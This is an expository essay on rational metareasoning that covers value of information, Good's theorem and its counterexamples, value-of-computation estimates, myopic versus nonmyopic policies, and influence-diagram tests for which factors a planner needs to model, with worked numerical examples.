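# Rational metareasoning and the value of information in deciding what a planner models

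## The question and the value of information

Rational metareasoning is the branch of decision theory that studies how an agent with limited resources should allocate its thinking. Standard decision theory begins with a finished description of a choice (the available actions, the ways the world might turn out, the payoffs) and works out which action is best. Metareasoning addresses which parts of that description are worth building, and when to stop building and act. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and it is a planner if it chooses actions by predicting their consequences.

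A planner makes predictions with a model, and almost anything could go into that model. Someone deciding whether to hold a garden party could consider the weather, the neighbours, the state of the lawn, which guests have fallen out with each other, and so on. Each of these is a factor, meaning a variable, object or dependency that a model may include or leave out. A narrow model has few factors and a wide one has many. The list of possible factors is endless and the planner's time is limited, so one family of theories proposes modelling a factor only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the resources spent learning about the factor and reasoning with it, both measured in the same units as the decision's payoff.

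This seems likely to produce narrow models, but that depends on how the gain from modeling more and the computation it requires change as a planner becomes more capable, which isn't obvious.

### Why planners need a rule for leaving things out

In classical theories of rational choice, people maximise expected utility, the average of how good an action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. These theories took for granted that people could do the calculation, but for many realistic problems no brain or computer can do it exactly. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that an account of rationality has to start from that fact. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes Simon's bounded rationality as fitting a decision strategy to both the structure of the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. Simon suggested satisficing,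 which means going through the options and taking the first that is good enough.

Computer scientists later developed a stricter standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine when no other program the machine could run would perform better. Some program always meets this standard because the comparison covers only programs the machine can run, but the definition gives a designer little help in finding it. The rule about factors is more local. It considers one candidate factor at a time and compares the benefit of including it with the extra computation required.

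Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, supplied the axioms of modern Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, an ideal planner assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Savage meant the theory only for "small worlds". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs that Savage quoted to explain that a world is small if the planner can always look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

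According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, a planner that looks before it leaps would have to go through every piece of information that might ever arrive, check what it would then believe, and adjust its opinions until they were all consistent with one another. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory where nobody could do this, which includes much of science. In Binmore's example, nobody would blame Newton for failing to explore whether velocities near the speed of light add up in the ordinary way. A planner in a large world has to ration its computing capacity, and Binmore, following Simon, expects it to look harder at events that seem likely than at those that seem barely possible. He adds that no formal model exists of how to ration well. The rule about factors is an attempt at one, at least for factors that the planner can already name.

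Savage recognized that thinking takes effort. In his example, a person is about to open two eggs and can win a prize by guessing which of them is good. Savage's theory requires that the guess not depend on the size of the prize, yet he conceded that someone might change the guess when the prize went from a penny to a dollar, because a penny had not been worth careful thought. He set this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort. He wrote that it would be more realistic to treat calculation "as itself an act" that the person must decide on, but he suspected that any formal attempt would end in an endless regress, presumably because deciding whether to calculate takes calculation too. Later theorists of metareasoning did treat calculation as an act to be decided on. The egg example also illustrates one side of the dispute about breadth, that a person thinks about more things when the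 prize is larger.

Artificial intelligence ran into its own version, the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with one formula for how painting an object changes its colour and another for how moving it changes its position. Neither formula lets the program conclude that an object keeps its colour when it is moved. The programmer has to add another formula for that, and for nearly every other pairing of an action with a property it doesn't change, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N formulas. Logicians have more or less solved this problem, but philosophers still ask the wider question it raised, of how a planner can tell what it may safely ignore without checking everything first.

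Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* makes the point with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. R1 pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but did not infer that the bomb would come out with the wagon. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving something about how many times the wagon's wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

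Better knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett supposes that the robot has perfect probabilities for everything, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon, but it still has to find that number among all the others in time. He concludes that the robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first examining each item.

Bounded rationality offers a partial reply. People often miss consequences, as beginners at chess do, so a machine with limited computing power may reasonably miss some too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this justifies having a boundary around what one considers but doesn't say where the boundary should be. The rule about factors places it at the point where the benefit of including a factor no longer justifies the computation it requires. But a planner that worked out both quantities for every conceivable factor might, like R2D1, still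 be calculating when it needed to act.

### How much a piece of information is worth

To apply the rule at all, a planner needs a number for the gain. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to get one in a 1966 paper called "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprinted. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so that an investor's ruin and an unusual supper carry the same amount of it if they are equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also took in what the news is good for. His answer, the value of information, is the expected payoff of the best action chosen after learning, minus the expected payoff of the best action chosen now:

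VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here a is an available action, U(a) is its payoff, and e is something the planner might find out, with probability P(e). In the first term the planner learns e and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick a single action for all cases.

The expected value of a finding that reveals a factor's true state with certainty is called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Howard illustrated it by imagining that one could hire a clairvoyant. No real evidence about the factor can be worth more, so the EVPI is an upper limit on the resources worth using to investigate it. Howard compared it to the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, which cannot be built but gives engineers a standard for measuring real engines.

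The formula suits a planner that cares only about average payoff. For planners that dislike risk, different measures of the value of information can give different results. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility from the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information.

*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1993) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A host must choose whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. The chance of rain is 0.4, and payoffs run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

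| | Rain (0.4) | Sun (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

If the host must act now, indoors is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61. A host who knew the weather in advance would go indoors in rain and outdoors in sun, for an expected value of 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.868. The EVPI is the difference, 0.258. All of this value comes from cases in which the information changes the host's action. Without it, the host would choose indoors, so it changes the choice only if the day is sunny. This happens with probability 0.6 and improves the party by 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, which gives 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.258.

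Poh and Horvitz imagine an expensive telephone service that gives very accurate weather forecasts. If a call costs the equivalent of 0.3, the host should not make it, however good the forecasts are, because the price exceeds the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). At 0.2, the decision depends on how accurate the forecaster is. Suppose the forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether the weather turns out rainy or sunny. The host hears "sun" with probability 0.56 and goes outdoors, or hears "rain" with probability 0.44 and stays in, for an expected value of 0.763 before paying for the call. This is 0.153 more than without the forecast, which is less than the price of 0.2, so the call is not worth making. Poh and Horvitz report that the EVPI also limits the value of enlarging the model, since no added conditioning factor, such as wind speed, can be worth more.

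The EVPI is as high as 0.258 largely because the host is nearly undecided. With these payoffs, outdoors is the better choice when the chance of rain, r, is below about 0.39 (the paper prints 0.38), and the host's estimate of 0.4 is just above that. The EVPI is 0.67r below the switch point and 0.43(1 − r) above it, so it is highest where the two actions have equal expected value. At r = 0.7, the host is fairly sure that indoors is right, and the EVPI is only 0.129.

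Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know its cost of doing the work, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. It gets the contract if it bids below its rivals, and then earns its bid minus its cost. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96.

Knowing its own cost beforehand would raise that profit by only 1/96, while knowing the rivals' lowest bid would double it, adding 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. This is because the rivals' bid determines whether the company wins, and a company that knew it could bid just below it. A planner should therefore rank factors by how much better it could act if it knew them, rather than by how uncertain it is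 about them.

In the auction, knowing both quantities is also worth more than the sum of their separate values, 29/96 compared with 28/96, even though the two are statistically independent. A company that knows only the rivals' bid can still win the contract at a price below its own cost. One that knows only its cost can avoid that, but has to guess how low to bid. If it knows both, it can bid just under its rivals whenever that covers its cost, and stay out otherwise. In other problems this difference could be much larger, and a planner that tested each factor alone might reject a pair that was well worth including.

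### Why free information never hurts, and when it does

In both examples, information had a positive value. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free information can never have a negative expected value for a planner that updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof and covers its precursors. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, Janina Hosiasson argued along closely related lines in 1931, and Savage's book contained another version.

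The action that looks best now, b, will still be available whatever the planner finds out, so the best action after any finding is worth at least as much as b is worth given that finding. The same holds when both values are averaged over all the possible findings, weighted by their probabilities. The average for b is its present value, because a Bayesian planner's present beliefs are the average of the beliefs it may come to hold. The average for the best actions is at least as high, because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

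The two sides are equal, and the information has no value, when a single action stays best after every finding the planner thinks possible. This can happen even when the finding is informative. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the host can consult a forecaster who is right 60% of the time. A forecast of sun lowers the chance of rain to about 0.61, which is still above the switch point of 0.39. The host therefore keeps the party indoors whatever the forecaster says, and the forecast has no value.

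A finding can also be worthless because something else the planner knows already covers it. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, works with influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem with arrows between its uncertainties, choices and payoffs. In one of them, the planner has observed five variables by the time of its last decision, but four of them add nothing once it knows the remaining one. Shachter gives a fast procedure for finding the observations a decision needs, and for problems like this it identifies what the planner may ignore. However, someone must first draw the diagram with all five variables in it.

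Exceptions to Good's theorem arise when its conditions are violated. Schwarz collects several in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In the simplest, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it makes the decision worse because it spoils the novel. This violates the proof's assumption that learning a fact doesn't change the payoffs of the actions.

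The more important case for planning is the one in which other agents react to what the planner knows, or to their guess about what it will find out. Schwarz's example involves a reliable predictor and two boxes. If the predictor expected the chooser to look out of the window to see whether it is raining, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she expected the chooser not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the chooser takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. After looking, the chooser becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which beforehand was worth only 50 cents on average. Looking is free, but it lowers the chooser's expected payoff by 50 cents. The reasoning assumes causal decision theory, on which an action's value depends only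 on what it brings about, and predictors of this kind are rare.

Similar but more ordinary cases are common. Howard's figure of 27/96 for knowing the rivals' lowest bid holds only if the rivals bid as they otherwise would. If they learned that the company had seen their bids, they would presumably change them, and the company could end up worse off than if it had never looked. The theorem covers a single planner whose environment doesn't react to what the planner learns.

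It also assumes that the planner will use the information correctly. Suppose the chance of rain is again 0.7, but the forecaster chooses each forecast by tossing a coin and the host fully believes it. Half the time the host moves the party outdoors, for an expected payoff of 0.30, and half the time keeps it indoors, for 0.64. The average is 0.47, compared with 0.64 for a host who never heard the forecast. For a planner that overreacts to weak evidence, modeling a factor can therefore have negative value, even before subtracting the cost of the computation.

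### Two answers about breadth

Good's theorem was a reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given who the jockey is, and another given the jockey and many other facts. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, and Ayer wanted to know why anyone should prefer to bet using the second probability. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high. He counted consulting one's own records as an observation, so the proof, which concerns evidence yet to be gathered, also covers the evidence already in hand that Ayer was asking about. If consulting the records takes almost no time or effort, the planner should keep doing so until they run out.

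Taken at face value, this is an argument for very wide models. If learning and thinking used no resources, a planner would have no reason to leave out any factor that might change an action, apart from the exceptions above. So if a competent planner's model is narrow, either the omitted factors must not change what it does, or they would, but the benefit must be too small to justify the resources needed to include them.

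One answer is that the computation required to consider each factor is enough to keep a planner's model small, even if the planner is very capable. Most factors would change few decisions, and only slightly, while every added factor makes later reasoning longer. A planner that is good at its job would therefore model little more than the job requires.

On the other answer, planners use narrow models when decisions are minor and computing is expensive, and the models will widen when those conditions change. Suppose the party becomes a much bigger event, and every payoff in the table is a thousand times larger. The EVPI of the weather rises from 0.258 to 258, while the telephone call costs the same as before. The call is now clearly worth making, and so are enquiries about the wind and the lawn that the host would never have bothered with. Cheaper computing also widens the model, because it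 lowers the cost of reasoning about a factor without changing the gain. If this is right, the model grows whenever the stakes (the payoff differences between the available actions) rise or computing gets cheaper, and an observer who knew the gains and costs could predict which factors the planner would add next.

Both views are fully compatible with the rule. They differ on how many factors offer a gain slightly too small to justify the effort of reasoning about them, and on how quickly that effort grows as the planner adds them to the model.

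## How the value of a computation is estimated

A planner can change its decision by reasoning as well as by getting new information from outside, such as a weather forecast. A driver choosing between two routes may have the map, the speed limits and the list of roadworks, and still not know which route is quicker until they calculate the travel times. The calculation adds nothing about the roads that didn't already follow from what the driver knew, but it can change which route looks best. A planner can therefore value a step of reasoning in much the same way as it values a forecast.

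*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when James Matheson borrowed it from Howard's work on information and I. J. Good independently proposed it for controlling search in chess programs. It was developed further in the late 1980s. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) pointed out that the axioms of probability and utility don't determine which propositions a planner should represent or how long it should reason about them. Horvitz divided the value of running a computation into the benefit of its result to the decision and the harm done by the reasoning itself, mainly through delay. When delay is very harmful, a rough method can be more valuable than a complete analysis, which Horvitz thought could lead even the strictest formalists to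 admire heuristics.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general theory in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. As Liu (1999) explains in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, they defined the value of a computation as its benefit minus the cost of the time it takes. In the notation used above for the value of information, this is

VOC(c) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)] − price(c)

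where c is a computation and r is a result it might produce. Apart from the price, this is Howard's formula with the result of a calculation in place of a finding about the world. The stopping rule follows directly: run the computation with the highest value, update the estimates, and repeat until no computation has a positive value. Then take the action that looks best.

P(r) is slightly odd because it assigns a probability to the result of a calculation the planner could simply do. An ideal Bayesian would already know the result. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, treat it as an unknown quantity and suggest that a program can learn from past problems how its estimates tend to change as it keeps calculating.

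In one example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure may cause a cardiac arrest, but needless ventilation could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right choice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. Computing that probability exactly, from a network of 37 medical variables, meant solving 144 smaller problems at about 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour in all. The program instead kept an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. In preliminary trials, the program gained a large fraction of the value of the full calculation long before that calculation would have finished.

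The example also shows that the loss from delaying action to think can vary. Delay harms this patient only if she is in respiratory failure, so Horvitz and colleagues modeled the value of treating her as decreasing over time. Russell and Wefald simplified by assuming that the loss from delay depends only on how long the computation takes.

### Where thinking pays

Suppose the driver knows that route A is worth 10. Route B's worth is uncertain, and the driver's beliefs about it follow a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 3. Without further thought, the driver takes A. The benefit of working out B exactly comes from the cases in which B turns out to be worth more than 10. Russell (2013; first presented in 1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the formula for a computation about an option that doesn't currently look best:

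benefit = ∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

Here α is the value of the current best option and p(x) is the probability density of the other option's new estimate. For the two routes, the benefit is about 0.76, because B has a 37% chance of being better than A and, when it is, is better by about 2.1 on average. If doing the calculation loses the driver the equivalent of 0.5, the driver should still do it, because the benefit is larger.

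| Mean of B | Standard deviation of B | Chance that B beats A | Benefit of working out B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 37% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 10 | 27% | 1.69 |

If B's mean were 4, working it out would be worth only about 0.03, because B would almost never turn out to be the better route. The value is nearly as low when B's mean is 9 but the driver is fairly sure of it. Thinking is worthwhile when the options are uncertain and close relative to that uncertainty. In the last row, B looks much worse than A, but the driver knows so little about B that thinking about it is worth more than in the first row.

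A rough calculation can have a higher net value than an exact one. Suppose the driver could make a quick estimate of B that resolves a bit less than half of the variance, giving the new estimate a standard deviation of 2 around 9 instead of 3. Its benefit is about 0.40. Subtracting 0.1 for the computation leaves 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the exact calculation after subtracting 0.5.

Russell applied the formula to the board game Othello. A game program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, and most positions in the tree cannot affect which move looks best, whatever their value turns out to be. Russell derived tests that let the program find and skip these positions. He then played it against alpha-beta search, a standard method that also skips some positions but otherwise searches to a fixed depth. He set the weight on computing time so that his program would at least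 match its opponent. Against an opponent looking six moves ahead, it won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions, about a sixtieth of the opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to say much about which program played better.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The formula values one computation at a time, and real thinking usually takes many. What the first step is worth then depends on which steps the planner would take after it. Hay and colleagues handle this by describing thinking itself as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action moves an agent from one state to another and yields a reward. In a metalevel decision process, the states are the planner's beliefs, given the results of its computations so far. The available actions are to run another computation, which yields a reward of −c (the price), or to stop. Stopping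 pays the expected value of whichever real action looks best at that point. The total value of a policy for thinking is

E[ −c·N + maxᵢ μᵢ ]

where N is the number of computations it runs and μᵢ is the expected worth of action i when it stops.

The driver's problem is a very small process of this kind. Stopping at once is worth 10. Working out B leads to a state in which the driver can take the better of the two routes, which is worth 10.76 on average. Subtracting 0.5 for the computation makes computing first worth 10.26.

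In larger problems, scoring each computation separately and always running the one with the highest score can fail, as Hay and colleagues show with an example. The first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with each option's two values equally likely. A third option has a known value. The planner can find out the true worth of the first or second option, but each check subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the third option is worth 0, the planner should check the first option first, for an expected total of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 if it starts with the second. If the third option is worth 1, it should start with the second, for 1.20 compared with about 1.14. The value of the third option therefore affects which of the other two the planner should check first, even though that value is already known. Likewise, a planner deciding which factors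 to investigate can't use one fixed ranking of the factors for every decision.

They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is never more than the EVPI divided by the utility lost to each computation. If the driver calculated B in small steps that each reduced utility by 0.01, the best policy would take at most 76 of them on average.

This limit applies to the average, and a planner can exceed it in a particular decision without making a mistake. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The planner can simulate the second option as often as it likes. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. With a suitable penalty for each simulation, the best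 policy is to continue until one count is two ahead of the other. After each pair of simulations, the counts have a 4/9 chance of being equal again (given as 1/3 in the paper), so the number of simulations has no upper bound. An unlucky planner can therefore incur a total penalty greater than the initial value of perfect information.

### The myopic estimate and the two coins

Solving a metalevel decision process exactly is only feasible for small problems, because the number of possible sequences of computations grows quickly. The usual shortcut is the myopic estimate, which values each computation as if the planner had to act immediately afterward. The VOC formula above, used on its own, is a myopic estimate. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and uses the myopic estimate to decide how many times to refine each prediction.

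The myopic estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose someone has tossed two fair coins and covered them, and a planner wins a prize of 1 for guessing correctly whether they match. A blind guess is right half the time, so it is worth 0.5. Looking at one coin doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Looking at both makes the guess certain, so the two looks together are worth 0.5, though each alone is worth 0. If each look costs 0.1, the planner should look at both coins, for a net gain of 0.3. A myopic planner values each look at −0.1 and looks at neither. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012; first presented in 2005) uses two random bits with this structure to show that information need not have diminishing returns.

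In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013; first presented in 1991) note that the myopic procedure contradicts its own assumption, because it values each test as though it were the last but considers another after making it.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends a computation, the best policy also keeps computing, so a myopic planner may stop too early but never too late. The rule is exact when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that this condition can fail even in very simple diagnostic models, because a planner may need several observations before it changes its action.

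*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) gives a more realistic case. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run slow computer simulations of the damage to each city. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is heavily hit costs 20, so evacuation is right when the chance of heavy damage is above 5%. Every city starts at 10%. Under the manager's initial beliefs in the paper, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to exactly 5%, where evacuating and not evacuating are equally good. The first simulation therefore has a myopic value of zero. Two reassuring simulations lower the chance to 3.3%, which makes not evacuating the better choice. Committing to two simulations is worth about 0.285 per city, before subtracting their cost.

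If a planner's model is narrow because the planner tested factors one at a time, the narrowness comes from the way it estimated their value, and is only weak evidence that the missing factors weren't worth including.

It is less clear how often this happens. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which a myopic rule made little difference to the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call the assumption untenable in general, but their Othello program relied on it and still soundly beat alpha-beta search.

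Heckerman and colleagues offer one of several partial repairs. They apply the myopic rule first. If no single test is worth making, they rank the tests by net value, then value the top two together, then the top three, and so on. This requires valuing only as many sets as there are tests, whereas a full analysis must consider every possible sequence. The method can find a pair of tests worth making when neither is worth making alone, though it may miss a good combination whose tests are scattered through the ranking. For large sets, it also needs a statistical shortcut that assumes the tests are independent once the true diagnosis is known. The two coins violate this assumption, because if they are known to match, seeing one reveals the other.

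Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only computations about a single option. In a test with 25 options, it did better than every other policy tested, while the myopic policy soon got stuck in positions where no single computation could change its choice. The blinkered policy assumes that each computation bears on only one option. This is often false in planning, because many plans can share the same first step.

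### Learning to estimate the value

Callaway and colleagues start from the fact that the true benefit of a computation, followed by the best further thinking, lies between two quantities that are easier to work out. It is at least the myopic value, since the planner could always stop after one step. It is at most the EVPI, since no amount of thinking can do better than knowing everything. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture:

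VOC(c) ≈ w₁ · myopic value(c) + w₂ · EVPI + w₃ · EVPI(c) − w₄ · price(c)

EVPI(c) is the value of perfect information about only the quantities that computation c is relevant to. The planner needs it because the full EVPI can greatly overestimate the value of a computation when there are many unknowns and only a few are worth thinking about. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on the penalty for computation is at least 1 and can be larger, because a planner that performs one computation will often perform more. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that yield the most reward after subtracting that penalty.

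In the coin problem, the myopic value of the first look is 0 and the EVPI is 0.5. Weighting the two equally would give an estimate of 0.25 before costs. If each look costs 0.1, that is enough for the planner to look at the first coin, whether the cost is subtracted once or twice. After the first look, even the myopic value of the second is 0.5.

The first test was to guess which of two outcomes would occur, such as whether a stock will rise or fall, with up to 29 opportunities to gather evidence beforehand. Callaway and colleagues could solve this problem exactly, so they checked which weights best reproduced the true value of a computation. With a penalty of 0.1 per computation, the myopic value alone was enough. With a penalty of 0.001, the best fit gave the EVPI a weight of 0.76 and the myopic value a weight of 0.46, and multiplied the penalty by 4.5. The myopic value treats the next computation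 as the last, which is right when the penalty is high enough to justify only one more. When the penalty is low, the planner will probably perform several more, so the myopic estimate is least reliable.

Several methods were then compared on two harder problems. In the first, the planner chose among two to five options after simulating them. In the second, it planned a path through a branching tree whose rewards it could uncover one at a time. The scores are average payoffs minus the cost of computation, and the tree scores are per step of the path.

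| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | computed only for small trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Thinking as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

In trees small enough for the best policy to be computed, the learned policy achieved 98.4% of its score. The myopic policy scored noticeably lower because it stopped early, but thinking as much as possible was far worse. A standard deep reinforcement-learning network was trained on the first of these two problems without being given the value-of-information quantities. It scored only 0.58, despite training on more than five times as many episodes.

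In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours to divide among simulations of 10 or 30 cities. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, even after allowing for the time it took to choose which simulations to run. The advantage was larger with 30 cities.

The time needed to compute the EVPI exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, so the method becomes slow for wide models, where there are many factors to choose from. The method also assumes that the planner has an accurate description of its own computations and how each one changes its beliefs.

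### Search as computation allocation

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov 2027; first posted in 2026) extends the metalevel decision process to any procedure that computes before giving an answer and is judged only on that answer and how much computation it used. This covers programs with a fixed computation budget, programs penalized for each step, and programs that must run until they can prove their answer correct. It excludes planners that act while they are still computing, because the world may change in the meantime.

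In many searches, a computation is useful mainly because it makes other computations possible. A route-finding program has to explore a junction to learn which roads lead out of it before it can explore those roads. Exploring the junction may be essential even if its myopic value is zero, for much the same reason as looking at the first coin.

Tuisov shows that some familiar search methods can be derived from the value of computation by making several approximations. Weighted A\*, a common route-finding method, always explores the place with the lowest g + w·h, where g is the known cost of getting there, h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and w sets how much that estimate counts. This rule maximises the myopic value of computation if the program has already found a route, every exploration takes the same amount of computation, exploring a place reveals the best route through it, and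 the errors in the estimates g + w·h all follow the same distribution. None of these assumptions is exactly true in practice, but knowing them helps predict when the rule should work well and decide what to change when it doesn't.

UCT, a method that many game programs have used to choose which lines of play to simulate, needs more drastic approximations. It treats each position in the tree as a separate choice and favours moves it has tried less often, whether or not they could affect the move it finally makes. Hay and colleagues had already argued that UCT rests on a theory of gambling machines, where every trial has real winnings and losses, whereas a simulated move takes the same amount of computation however badly it turns out. They changed a Go program so that it chose its first simulated moves by estimated value of information and saved unused simulations for later turns. On a small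 board, it won up to 64% of its games against the UCT version.

Another common shortcut is to run whichever computation is expected to yield the most information. Tuisov proves that this can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a planner must guess two unknown bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the penalty for a wrong guess is only 0.01. The second is 1 with probability 0.1, and the penalty is 1. Revealing the first bit yields more than twice as much information as revealing the second, but it reduces the expected penalty by only 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the second. As the penalty for the first bit shrinks toward zero, the ratio between these reductions grows without limit.

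If a computation is expected to yield I nats (natural units) of information about everything that affects the payoff, and the worst possible loss is L, then its myopic value is at most L·√(I/2). A planner could use this bound to dismiss computations that would yield very little information, but the bound covers only one step. For example, when the payoff depends on whether two coins match, either coin alone carries no information about the match. The bound correctly puts the value of looking at one coin at zero, so a planner that relied on it would still never look at both.

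## How the value of adding a factor to a model is estimated

A driver who calculates a travel time uses a model that already contains the road, whereas adding a factor changes the model. A host who starts to consider the wind must estimate how likely a strong wind is and how it would affect the chance of rain, and every later calculation then has one more variable. For some factors, the planner can skip weighing this extra work against the gain, because the structure of the problem shows that they cannot improve the decision.

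### Ruling factors out without numbers

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that uses a program to predict new students' grades. The program is given each student's gender and high school, and its payoff depends on the accuracy of its prediction. In the paper's diagram, a student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and the education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. Using the high school can therefore improve the program's prediction, but using gender can't, whatever the exact probabilities are.

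The same reasoning works for any influence diagram with a single decision. To test a factor, draw an arrow from it to the decision, as if the planner would learn it before acting. Then trace every path from the factor to the payoffs that the decision can influence, ignoring which way the arrows point. The factor X has no value of information if

X ⊥ U | D, O

where U stands for those payoffs, D for the decision and O for everything else the planner observes before deciding. The symbol ⊥ means that D and O between them leave no open path from X to U.

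A known variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it. Race affects the grade only through the high school, so once the school is known, race gives no more information about the grade. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point to. It blocks the path unless the planner knows its value or the value of one of its effects. With two fair coins, for example, seeing one gives no information about the other until someone reveals whether they match.

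If the university removed the high school from the program's inputs, race could become useful as evidence about the school. So the test has to be rerun whenever the planner's other information changes.

Earlier researchers had shown that a factor has no value if it fails this test. Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more, because for every factor that passes, some set of probabilities and payoffs fits the diagram and makes the factor valuable. In the simplest case, the factor is the result of a coin toss and the planner wins 1 for calling it correctly, so knowing the result raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Both coins in the matching problem also pass. Seeing one of them is worth nothing while the other is fair, but would be worth something if the other were biased. A planner using this test would therefore keep both coins, whereas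 a myopic planner dismisses them.

Planners usually make several decisions, and what one decision needs to take into account can depend on the others. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that the test extends to many such problems. Their procedure removes useless observations one at a time, because removing one can make another useless, and the order of removal doesn't affect the result. The procedure requires that the planner be able to choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is always true of a planner that remembers everything it has seen and done.

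Planners with limited memory are harder to analyse. Suppose a planner sees the result of a coin toss, writes a note, and later has to call the result using only the note. Reading the note raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the planner's own earlier action is a factor worth observing. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) use a problem of this form in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. They show that one condition in the leading test for planners with limited memory is necessary, but it was still an open question whether the whole test rules out everything it could.

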